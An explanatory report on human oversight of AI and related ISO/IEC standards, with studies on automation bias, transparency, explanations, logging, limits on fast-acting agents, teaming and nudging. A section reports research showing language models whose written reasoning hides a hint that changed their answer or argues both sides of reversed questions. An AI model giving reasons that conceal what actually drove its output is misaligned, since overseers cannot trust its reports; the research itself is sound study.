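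*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals prevent discrimination by an AI system. 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender but were still affected by the participants' own biases.

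This is strong evidence against relying on oversight to remove bias, because the sample was large and the participants were professionals in the relevant fields. It does not show that they would miss every kind of error. Discrimination is particularly hard to see in a single case, because each rejection may look reasonable. The pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions, which an overseer who handles one application at a time cannot do. In interviews after the experiment, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, so some may have had little motive to look for discrimination.

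Medical images can be used to test people against known correct answers. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was correct.

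| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the difference arises because correct suggestions help radiologists who would otherwise have been wrong. But even the most experienced group was wrong on more than half of the images with incorrect suggestions, so a hospital could not have relied on its radiologists to catch the system's mistakes.

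Knowledge of AI does not solve the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. The study was small, and the comparison again combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

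Overseers can also make a system worse by changing correct outputs. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors that the overseer corrects and w the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. Oversight reduces the total number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions. An overseer who corrects 40 of them but wrongly changes 5% of the 900 correct decisions adds 45 new errors, raising the total to 105. As systems become more accurate, there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil, so the overseer has to be more selective. This count ignores severity. Oversight could still be worthwhile if the 40 corrections prevented deaths and the 45 mistakes caused short delays.

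Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a related pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An organisation that adds a reviewer because its AI system is excellent may therefore get less from the review than it expects. The experiments measured task performance, though, and people may be involved for other reasons, such as hearing an appeal or taking responsibility.

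### What can make oversight effective

Supporters of human oversight can reply that many of these failures come from asking too much of badly supported reviewers. On this view, oversight should work better when organisations give overseers the right skills, enough time, real authority and a good interface.

Crick (2026) takes this position in *Human rights in the loop*, which discusses a September 2026 report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee concluded that a person's presence alone does not amount to meaningful involvement. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Mondaq's *The Difference Between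 An AI Control And A Description Of One* similarly argues that company policies promising human review often leave out what the reviewer sees, how long the review may take and whether the reviewer can reject an output without penalty.

The experiments give this reply some support. Experienced radiologists reached the right answer despite a wrong suggestion more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study needed guidance on when to override a recommendation, and an employer can provide that guidance.

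Interface design can also improve human oversight. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI recommendation, for example by requiring them to make their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did. Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An employer who chooses the interface that staff prefer may therefore make oversight worse.

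In the retailer's case, recruiters could score an application before they see its rank. This would reduce the time the software saves, so the retailer might do it only for a random sample. It would still need its monthly comparison of rankings by age to reveal patterns that reviewers miss in single cases.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that focusing on the relationship between one person and one system is too narrow, even when that relationship is well designed, because the quality of oversight depends on relationships among people, including those who shape a system and those it affects. For example, if the van operators can tell the engineers that the vans handle a certain junction badly, the company can fix the fault once instead of relying on operators to catch it every day. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much such cooperation helps.

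The reply is right that the conditions of oversight matter, but good conditions may not be enough. The doctors in Pakistan had training, and very experienced radiologists still followed many wrong suggestions. An organisation can test its own overseers by inserting known errors into their work and counting how many they catch, with safeguards so that no error reaches a customer or patient. If they catch 40%, the organisation should plan for the other 60% with better models, automatic limits or a narrower use of the system.

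### Agents that act faster than people can review

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, sending messages or making payments, often without waiting for approval. Suppose a company's agent for processing supplier invoices takes 600 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing every action would take five hours for each hour the agent works, so the company would need five full-time reviewers and would lose most of the benefit of the agent.

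The company can instead require approval only for actions that it cannot undo. If 12 of the 600 actions are payments, one person can review them in 36 minutes, at three minutes each. The difficulty is classifying the actions correctly. If a supplier's bank details are changed, someone can change them back, but the next payment may go to a thief first, so the company also has to consider what each action could lead to.

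For actions that no one approves in advance, the company can limit the damage that occurs before someone intervenes. If an agent sends r messages a minute and a person needs T minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent, it sends r × T messages before it is stopped. At ten messages a minute and 15 minutes to intervene, that is 150 messages. The company can reduce this number by detecting problems sooner or by capping the agent's speed. A cap of two messages a minute would reduce it to 30.

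ISO/IEC TS 8200 suits agents better than its date suggests, because its controller can be software. A program can block any payment above a limit within milliseconds, when a human reviewer would be too slow. TS 8200 also defines an atomic operation, which a system is guaranteed either to complete or not to perform at all. If someone stops an agent after it has recorded an invoice as paid but before it has sent the money, the accounts will be wrong. Treating both steps as one atomic operation would prevent this.

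The parts of the framework that depend on known states fit less well for an agent that writes its own plans and uses outside tools. Such an agent can get into far more situations than a van that drives, waits or parks, and designers will not be able to list them all. They can more easily control what the agent has access to, for example by giving it no password for the payment system and letting it only prepare payments for approval.

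An automatic limit does not replace human oversight as 42105 describes it, because people must still control and monitor the system, though they can do so at a slower pace. A manager can set the payment limit, read a daily summary of what the program blocked, investigate unusual cases and suspend the agent. The time budget then applies to the manager. If the daily summary is the only warning, the agent can make mistakes for up to a day before anyone sees them.

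The scope of 42105 does not exempt fast systems or specify how to oversee them. If an organisation can neither review an agent's actions in time nor limit their consequences automatically, it has no effective oversight of those actions, even if it has made someone responsible for them. It should then restrict what the agent may do until it can do one or the other.

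## ISO/IEC 12792, TS 6254 and 24970 on transparency, explanation and logs

A person who oversees an AI system needs to know what it is for, why it gave a particular result and what happened while it was running. ISO and IEC cover these needs in separate documents. ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information an organisation can give about a system. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes methods for explaining a system's results. ISO/IEC 24970, a final draft in June 2026, covers the logs in which a system records events.

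### Information, explanations and records

Suppose the lender in the 5338 example refuses a loan after its model estimates a 9% risk that the applicant will default. "The model uses debts and type of job" is information about the system and is the same for every applicant. "Your temporary job added three percentage points to your estimated risk" explains this applicant's result. A log entry showing that version 3 of the model scored the application at 10:42 records what the system did but does not explain the result.

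A lender can have transparency, explanations or logs without having the other two. It might publish a thorough description of its model and still be unable to explain why it refused any particular loan. It might also keep complete logs of scores that nobody in the company understands.

Experts have trouble with the terms too. In *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, Filip (2024) listed coordinating terms such as explainability, interpretability and transparency among the key issues for SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, which he led. TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) deals with the problem by treating explainability and interpretability as one subject and leaving out transparency.

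Even the definition of transparency varies. Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is transparent if appropriate information about it is made available to stakeholders, meaning the people and organisations with an interest in it. TS 6254 replaces "made available" with "communicated". A lender that describes its model on an obscure web page arguably meets the first definition but not the second.

### What ISO/IEC 12792 covers

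CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) reproduces the international text unchanged as a European standard. It sorts information into four levels, and the last column of the table shows who might need each level in the lender's case.

| Level | Examples of the information | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects | Staff, consumer groups |
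| System | Intended purposes, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, performance | Loan officers, auditors |
| Model | Algorithm, input features, how developers built the model, computing costs | Developers, auditors |
| Dataset | Provenance, properties, biases, preparation, maintenance | Developers, auditors |

Distinguishing the system from the model is useful because some important choices are not part of the model. For example, the lender's software declines applicants whose estimated risk is above 10%. If the lender lowered this limit to 8%, the software would decline more people, but the model and its accuracy would stay the same. Someone who read only the model's documentation would miss the change.

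Datasets have their own level because several systems can use the same data. If the lender also trains a fraud model on its loan records, the documentation for both systems can refer to the same description of those records.

Some of the context information is specific. For example, 12792 defines power usage effectiveness as the total energy a data centre consumes divided by the energy its computing equipment consumes. A data centre that uses 12 gigawatt-hours, 10 of them for computing, has a ratio of 1.2. If two suppliers use this definition, a customer can compare their figures, though the ratio does not show how much energy a particular model needs.

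ISO/IEC 12792 also suits systems that contain another company's model. Suppose the lender adds a supplier's language model to summarise bank statements. The lender can describe the uses of the whole system, refer to the supplier's documents for the language model and write a new model-level description for its own credit model. It can leave out the supplier's list of recommended and precluded uses if that list is irrelevant to its system, but it should read the list first because it might warn against use in credit decisions. If the supplier's documents have gaps, referring to them will leave the same gaps in the lender's documentation.

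### Whether ISO/IEC 12792 obliges anyone to disclose information

ISO/IEC 12792 helps organisations identify what they could disclose, but leaves them to decide what to disclose. According to its overview, the elements in its taxonomy are useful to consider in at least some cases but may not apply to every system.

It gives several reasons for withholding information. Source code may be proprietary, a contract may prevent a company from naming who funded a dataset, and publishing data labellers' pay may breach their privacy. An organisation can also weigh the advantages and disadvantages of disclosing each item, including whether disclosure would harm people or break the law. The lender might reasonably keep its fraud checks secret, because criminals could use the details to evade them. But these clauses would not stop it from also withholding its error rate for temporary workers if it decided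 that publishing the figure would bring too much bad publicity.

European adoption does not change this, because it places duties on national standards bodies, not on companies. CEN approved the text on 29 August 2025, and the national standards bodies in CEN and CENELEC had until May 2026 to give it the status of a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

A buyer could use the taxonomy in a contract, for example by requiring the supplier to provide the system-level and dataset-level information listed in ISO/IEC 12792. Both sides could then use the standard to agree on what "limitations" or "provenance" covers. Article 13 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers certain information. Members of the public can use the taxonomy to find gaps in a company's disclosures, but the full text costs 181 Swiss francs (ISO/IEC, 2025).

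### What counts as an explanation in TS 6254

TS 6254 defines explainability as the property of an AI system that enables a given audience to understand the reasons for its behaviour. These reasons can be rationales or justifications. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information sufficient to choose a given result, whether or not that information affected the process.

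Suppose the lender's model scores an applicant at 9% mainly because of their postcode. The lender tells the applicant that the reason is high debts, which would also have been enough for a high score. This statement is a justification but not a rationale. TS 6254 counts both as explanations once expressed in a form people can understand. An applicant who receives an "explanation" should therefore ask whether it describes what actually affected the score.

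TS 6254 openly accepts a similar compromise for people who want to change a decision. Their explanation can focus on inputs they control and "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings. For example, the lender can reasonably tell an applicant that paying off a credit card would help, without describing hundreds of calculations. But the explanation becomes misleading if it leaves out the effect of the applicant's postcode because they cannot easily move house.

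### Who wants an explanation, and why

The right explanation depends on what its recipient can do with it. Technical details are useful to a developer, who can change the model, while a loan officer has to decide how far to rely on a score. TS 6254 gives similar examples of a judge with a defendant's risk score and a doctor considering whether to overrule an unusual diagnosis. Users may also want to justify their actions to other people or learn about the subject, as when a biologist discovers possible causes of a disease from a model's analysis of health data.

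Service providers may need explanations to show that they comply with the law, while policymakers may want to know what explanation methods can and cannot do. These aims can conflict. A provider trying to show that it acted properly has less reason to look for an embarrassing cause than a developer trying to fix it.

TS 6254 is also confusing about how to classify the applicant. It gives a loan applicant as an example of an end user, but it has a separate category for "AI subjects", the people a system affects. In the lender's case, the loan officer uses the system and the applicant is a subject. A company that plans explanations only for its users could overlook applicants, so it should list the people concerned by role, such as "applicant" or "loan officer".

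### Properties of explanations and families of methods

Before choosing a method, an organisation should work out what kind of explanation it needs. The properties in TS 6254 include the audience's expertise and the explanation's scope, completeness and depth. The scope can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering how the model generally reaches its predictions. An explanation can take the form of numbers, pictures, text, examples or an interactive tool, among others.

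TS 6254 divides the methods into four main families, with a separate clause on explaining data. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Family | How it works | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Studies errors and behaviour, or removes a part to see what changes | Compare errors for temporary and permanent workers |
| Post hoc methods | Analyse a model after training | Estimate how much each input raised one score |
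| Inherently interpretable components | Use models whose criteria people can follow | Add up points from a short published table |
| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Design the system's inputs, steps or outputs to be informative | Estimate spare income first, then risk |

The choice also depends on access to the model. TS 6254 distinguishes two meanings of "black box". With a closed box, a developer can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box does not hold its criteria in a form people can understand. A large neural network that the lender trains itself is opaque but not closed, because the lender can examine every parameter. A simple points table on a supplier's server could be closed without being opaque. For a closed box, the lender needs a method that works from inputs and outputs alone.

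An inherently interpretable model avoids some of these problems because the explanation comes from the model itself. However, making a model public does not in itself make it interpretable. TS 6254 notes that a structure with millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, even with full access.

### A feature attribution worked through

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to one result. A common method uses Shapley values, which were devised to divide the gains of cooperation fairly within a group. The method adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order.

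Suppose a simplified version of the lender's model uses only two inputs, type of job and level of debt, and gives these estimates of the risk of default:

| | Low debts | High debts |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 1% | 2% |
| Temporary job | 4% | 9% |

The applicant has a temporary job and high debts, so the estimate is 9%. The lender compares the applicant with a reference group divided equally among the four combinations. The group's average estimate is 4%, and the method has to divide the five-percentage-point difference between the two inputs.

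If the lender fixes only the job as temporary, half the group has low debts and half has high debts, so the average is (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5%. If it fixes only the debts as high, the average is (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5%.

- When the job comes first, it adds 6.5 − 4 = 2.5 points. When it comes second, it adds 9 − 5.5 = 3.5 points. The average is 3.
- When the debts come first, they add 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 points. When they come second, they add 9 − 6.5 = 2.5 points. The average is 2.

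The temporary job therefore contributes three percentage points and the high debts contribute two, together making up the difference between 4% and 9%. With ten inputs there would be 3,628,800 possible orders, so software usually samples them or uses a shortcut.

According to the table of estimates, paying off the debts would lower the applicant's estimated risk by five points, to 4%. The applicant could easily misread the attribution as meaning that it would fall by only two points, to 7%. The attribution assigns each input a share of the estimate's difference from an average, and does not predict what happens when one input changes. An applicant who wants to know what to do next needs a contrastive explanation, such as "with low debts, your estimated risk would have been 4%".

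The explanation also depends on the reference group. If the lender compares the applicant only with other temporary workers, the average is 6.5%. The job then contributes nothing, because everyone in the group has the same kind of job, and the debts account for the entire 2.5-point difference. Both calculations are correct, although the other one makes the job the main reason for the high score. A lender could choose the group that makes its model look fairer, so an auditor should ask which group it used and why.

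### Whether an explanation has to pass a test

TS 6254 describes explanation methods and gives guidance on choosing among them. It sets no minimum quality for an explanation. Its clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations is the natural place to start for a company designing its own test.

Two of the defined terms would also help. Simulatability is people's ability to work out a system's output in their heads from the information they receive. Behavioural accuracy is how well the results predicted from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. Suppose the lender explains its model to staff as "high risk if the job is temporary and debts are high". If this rule classifies 170 of 200 past applications the same way as the model, the match is 85%.

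A high figure does not prove that the explanation is faithful. The model might rely on postcodes in areas where many people have temporary jobs and high debts. The rule would then match most of the model's results without describing how the model reached them. The lender could test for this by changing only the postcode in a set of applications and seeing whether the scores change.

The introduction to TS 6254 presents its list of methods as something stakeholders can use to comply with regulatory requirements. This could give companies too much confidence, because using a listed method does not show that its results meet the requirements of any particular law. Filip also said that a key issue for the working group was the need for standards with verifiable requirements, suitable for harmonisation with regulation. TS 6254 supplies useful terms for such a standard, but someone else has to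 define what counts as meeting it.

### Logging under ISO/IEC 24970

ISO/IEC 24970 has more binding wording than the other two documents. Its enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), contains many clauses with "shall", though the committee may have changed some of them in the final draft.

The contents list groups the events that trigger a log entry under three headings. The last column gives illustrative examples.

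| Source of the trigger | Events | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes | An application gives a monthly income of €9 million |
| Automated monitoring | Attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift | The drift index passes 0.25 |
| Human oversight | Interventions by users or operators | A loan officer overrides a recommendation |

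An entry usually combines data about the event with its content. For the refused loan, it might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 12 March 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Source identifier | Credit model, version 3 |
| Event code | Prediction |
| Content | Application number, temporary job, high debts, estimated risk of 9% |
| Severity | Normal |

The organisation shall select the events to log according to risk and design the logging functions to represent those events accurately. The logs need not record everything, because logging takes up storage, can slow the system down and may collect unnecessary personal data.

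The technical documentation shall, as applicable, explain and justify the criteria for choosing which events to log. It shall also specify how the system deals with failures, such as a full log memory, but the draft does not prescribe a solution. The lender might stop scoring applications until there is space, which delays customers, or overwrite the oldest entries, which could destroy evidence that an investigator needs.

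Some of the requirements have broad conditions. Logging functions shall make it possible to trace connections between events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. Entries "should" have timestamps, while the timestamp "shall" be accurate and precise enough for the type of event. A company could therefore leave out timestamps and still conform, but any it includes must meet the accuracy and precision requirement.

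According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. If nobody at the lender expects the model to treat temporary workers unfairly, the log may lack the information needed to detect it. The lender should therefore review its choice of events after deployment and whenever its risk assessment changes.

### Using logs to monitor and investigate

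For monitoring, the lender looks for patterns across many log entries. It can calculate the drift index from logged inputs, compare scores between groups and count how often loan officers depart from the model's recommendation. Some problems, such as a series of software errors, need an immediate alert, while a monthly report may be enough for gradual changes.

An investigation usually starts from one event, such as the applicant's complaint about the refusal, and works backwards. If the log entries for the score, the explanation shown to the officer and the officer's decision share an application number, an investigator can put the events in order. The log might show that the officer refused the loan 20 seconds after opening the file. This would suggest that the officer had not properly reviewed the application, even though the model had worked as intended.

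The draft also uses terms from TS 8200 for a controller and the transfer of control, so logs could give the delivery company the records of real handovers it needs to check its time budget.

A log entry alone seldom explains a result. To calculate a feature attribution later, the lender needs the original inputs and the version of the model that produced the score. If the lender has deleted that version, or an outside supplier has withdrawn it, the lender can prove that the score was 9% but may be unable to find out why. For important decisions, the lender can avoid this by creating the explanation immediately and keeping it with the log.

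Keeping a complete copy of every application makes investigations easier, but it also exposes more personal data if the logs are stolen. The draft requires organisations to identify the security and privacy requirements for their logs, and it describes removing details that identify people. The lender could replace names with codes and keep the key in a separate system that only investigators can open.

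VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, summarises the draft's rules on storage and access. Companies should keep logs long term only where the law requires it, and set rules on who can read, write or delete entries. An outside party can receive logs only if it has permission and can store and delete them securely. VDE concludes that such measures "guarantee" auditable and trustworthy records. That is too strong, because a secure log can still lack an event that an auditor needs.

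### Whether ISO/IEC 24970 is finished

The enquiry vote on ISO/IEC 24970 ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, and in September 2026 a standards catalogue still listed it as a final draft (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970). DIN's project entry uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but labels the German version a final draft, so the year in the title does not show that ISO has published the standard. In December 2026, companies should treat 24970 as a draft unless ISO's catalogue shows stage 60.60 (published).

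CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the related European draft on logging under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, was also unfinished and went out for enquiry in May. It is a separate document, so publishing 24970 would not complete it.

### One refused loan under the three documents

An application with an estimated risk of 9% goes to a loan officer, who refused the loan in this example. The table shows what each person could receive if the lender applied all three documents carefully.

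| Person | Information about the system (12792) | Explanation of the result (TS 6254) | Record of events (24970) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | That the lender uses a model, and what the model considers | "With low debts, your estimated risk would have been 4%" | Usually nothing, unless the law gives access |
| Loan officer | Intended use, and a warning that the model is less accurate for temporary workers | Job adds three points and debts add two, compared with the reference group | Earlier scores and corrections for this application |
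| Auditor | Test results, data sources and risk procedures | The method, the reference group and tests of its accuracy | A sample of scores with the officers' decisions |
| Developer | Details of the model and training data | Attributions for many applications and an analysis of errors | Errors, drift alerts and inputs, without names where possible |

The applicant receives the least information, although the refusal affects them most. None of the three documents gives an applicant a right to an explanation, so any such right must come from the law.

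The explanations in the table also cover only the model's score. In TS 6254, a "decision" is an output of the AI system, so here it is the 9% estimate. The officer might have refused the loan for another reason, such as a missing document. An honest letter to the applicant would therefore give the officer's reasons as well as explain the score.

### Whether explanations help people judge AI output

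A loan officer who sees the two contributions may feel better informed but still miss a wrong score. The contents list of a March 2025 draft of TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes several possible reasons: confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload. Experiments support some of these concerns.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein et al., 2021) reports preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers varied the number of inputs and whether participants could see the model's workings, but kept its predictions the same. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse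 at detecting and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers thought information overload was the likely reason.

These results count against using simulatability as the test of an explanation. A loan officer could learn to predict the model's scores perfectly and still not notice when a score is wrong.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

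*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) offers more encouraging evidence. In its five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI system to solve mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was difficult and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

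This suggests that an explanation helps when checking it takes less effort than redoing the task. A route marked on a maze is easy to check, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. If the explanation states that a temporary job added three points, the officer has no easy way to tell whether three is the right number. An explanation that linked to the bank statement from which the system calculated the applicant's debts would be easier to check, because the officer could see whether the system had counted the same debt twice.

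Most participants in these experiments did short online tasks. Experienced loan officers might do better, or they might do worse if they have to process hundreds of applications a day. The lender can find out by running the inserted-error test from the previous section once with explanations and once without. It could also try having loan officers decide before they see the recommendation, a design from Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

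### How faithfully language models explain themselves

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which looks like a record of how they reached the result. Researchers have to test whether it includes what actually affected the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed an answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have known why the model had changed its answer.

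*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, tested models on ordinary questions without planted hints. For example, the researchers asked whether one thing was larger than another, then reversed the question. A model that answers yes both times contradicts itself, but it may give a plausible argument for each answer. The researchers found this kind of unfaithful reasoning in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

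The two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ so much because they measure different things. The 0.04% means that the model rarely contradicted itself in this way. The 25% is how often the model disclosed a hint when that hint had changed its answer. A consistent model can still fail to mention what influenced it, so the experiment with hints is the closer comparison for a lender worried about hidden use of postcodes.

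Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and their written reasons may be more or less faithful, so the lender has to test the version it uses. It could take 200 applications, change only the type of job and run each one again. If the model's recommendation changes in 80 cases but its written reasons mention the job in only 32 of those, they disclose the cause 40% of the time.

TS 6254 lists "rationale generation as auxiliary output" among its methods. The name overstates what the method provides, because TS 6254 requires a rationale to identify causes that affected the decision process. A written reason that leaves out the real cause is at most a justification. The same catalogue includes inherently interpretable models, where the explanation and the decision come from the same visible criteria. Assuming that all methods in a standard are equally reliable could therefore be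 a serious mistake.

A standard has good reason not to rank the methods, because their quality depends on the model, the task and the audience, and a ranking from 2025 could soon be wrong. But it could still require organisations to test whether their explanations are faithful and report the result. Until a standard does, a lender whose language model's written reasons included the cause in only 40% of the test cases should not send those reasons to applicants to explain a refusal. It can use a simpler model for the decision, or base its explanations on controlled changes to the inputs.

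## Draft standards on human-machine teaming and AI nudging

The documents on oversight and explanation mostly assume that an AI system produces a result and a person judges it. SC 42 is also drafting standards on two other kinds of interaction. In human-machine teaming, people and AI systems divide the work. In AI nudging, a system influences its user's choices.

In June 2026 none of the three teaming documents had reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies usually put a draft on sale, so outsiders could read little more than their titles and short abstracts. The nudging draft has reached that stage, and DIN sells the English text from €76.70. Its table of contents is free.

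### How a team differs from a supervised tool

A human-machine team is a group of at least one person and one machine that work towards a common goal and depend on each other's contributions. Each member does part of the work, some of which the others may never handle, whereas a supervisor checks work that the machine has already done.

Suppose the lender has to read applicants' incomes from 1,000 payslips, of which 700 are clear files and 300 are blurred photographs. The AI system misreads 1% of the clear files and 20% of the photographs. A clerk, who gets bored with easy files, misreads 4% of the clear files and 6% of the photographs. The figures are illustrative.

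| Arrangement | Errors in clear files | Errors in photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 7 | 60 | 67 |
| Clerk alone | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| AI system reads everything, clerk catches 40% of its errors | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| AI system reads the files, clerk reads the photographs | 7 | 18 | 25 |

Dividing the work gives the best result here because each partner is better at a different part of it. The result also depends on how accurately the files are sorted. If the system mistakes 100 of the photographs for clear files and reads them itself, the total rises to 39 and most of the advantage over checking disappears.

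Teamwork also creates problems that do not arise under supervision. Nobody looks at the seven errors in the clear files, so the lender has to decide who is responsible for them. The clerk needs to know which payslips the system has taken, and the system must be able to hand a difficult one back, which is a transfer of control in TS 8200's terms.

### The three teaming projects

ISO/IEC 25589 will be a framework for human-machine teaming. According to DIN's *Information technology*, work began in April 2025 in SC 42's working group on use cases and applications. DIN lists the project as a committee draft, one stage beyond its status in ISO's catalogue in June.

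A shared framework could be useful because research on the subject is scattered. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, found that most studies examine one aspect, such as trust, mental workload or the control of several robots. A designer who wants to know how these affect one another has to combine results from different disciplines, which often use different terms.

ISO/IEC 25880, *Artificial intelligence — Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming*, is the most important of the three for employers because it will contain requirements. According to its abstract, it will cover the use of teaming in the practical operation of an AI system and apply to everyone who develops, produces or uses AI applications. It is unclear from the abstract whether an employer would have to consult the staff in a team, measure the team's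 results or record who does what. DIN dates the start of the project to 17 June 2026, so a finished standard is probably years away.

ISO/IEC TR 42109 will collect use cases of human-machine teaming. By June 2026, the comment period on its committee draft had ended. Its examples may show how SC 42 distinguishes a team from an ordinary tool.

Organisations that need advice sooner can use the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, published for free by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It is written for engineers and contains a framework, a method for working with users and a set of requirements that developers can adapt to their own system.

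### When a team does better than its best member

In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, but better than people alone. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved choosing among options. In tasks that involved creating text, images or other content, the average result was positive but too uncertain to establish a gain.

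These findings are limited as evidence about teaming. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most tested older kinds of AI. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance, too few to show whether dividing the work helps.

A Swedish breast cancer screening trial of more than 105,000 women has since tested a form of divided work (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the AI group, software scored each X-ray for risk, and most of those with lower scores went to one radiologist instead of two. The AI group had 338 detected cancers, against 262 in a control group of almost the same size, and radiologists made 44% fewer readings. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so we cannot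 tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from dividing the work and how much from the marks. The trial did not test the software alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared clinicians working with a language model to the model alone. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases. Some worked with a model that made its own diagnosis, compared it with theirs and commented on the differences. They averaged 82% when they went first and 85% when the model did, against 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%. The difference between the teams and the model was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the clinicians improved on the model's accuracy.

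Results from creative work are more favourable. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) gave product development problems to 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. One person with AI produced solutions as good as those of two people without it, which shows that AI can replace some of the benefit of a colleague. Because the experiment did not test AI working alone, it does not show whether the person improved on what the AI would have produced.

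The newer results support dividing work between a person and an AI system when they have different strengths. They give little support to the idea that calling the system a teammate makes the team perform better than the system alone. To find out whether a team does perform better, an organisation should test the person, the AI system and the team on the same cases. It should repeat the test when it replaces the model, because a stronger model may leave the person less to contribute.

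### What AI adds to a nudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea of a nudge in 2008. They defined a nudge as a way of presenting a choice that changes people's behaviour predictably without removing any option or significantly changing financial incentives. A common example is a default. Countries that register people as organ donors unless they object have many more registered donors than countries where people have to sign up.

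AI personalizes nudges and adjusts them continuously. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (Ganapini and Panai, 2023) distinguishes two forms of AI nudging. In one, designers write the nudges, and the AI system chooses which to show each person, in what order and how often. In the other, the system finds its own ways to influence people by trying variations and keeping those that bring it closer to its goal.

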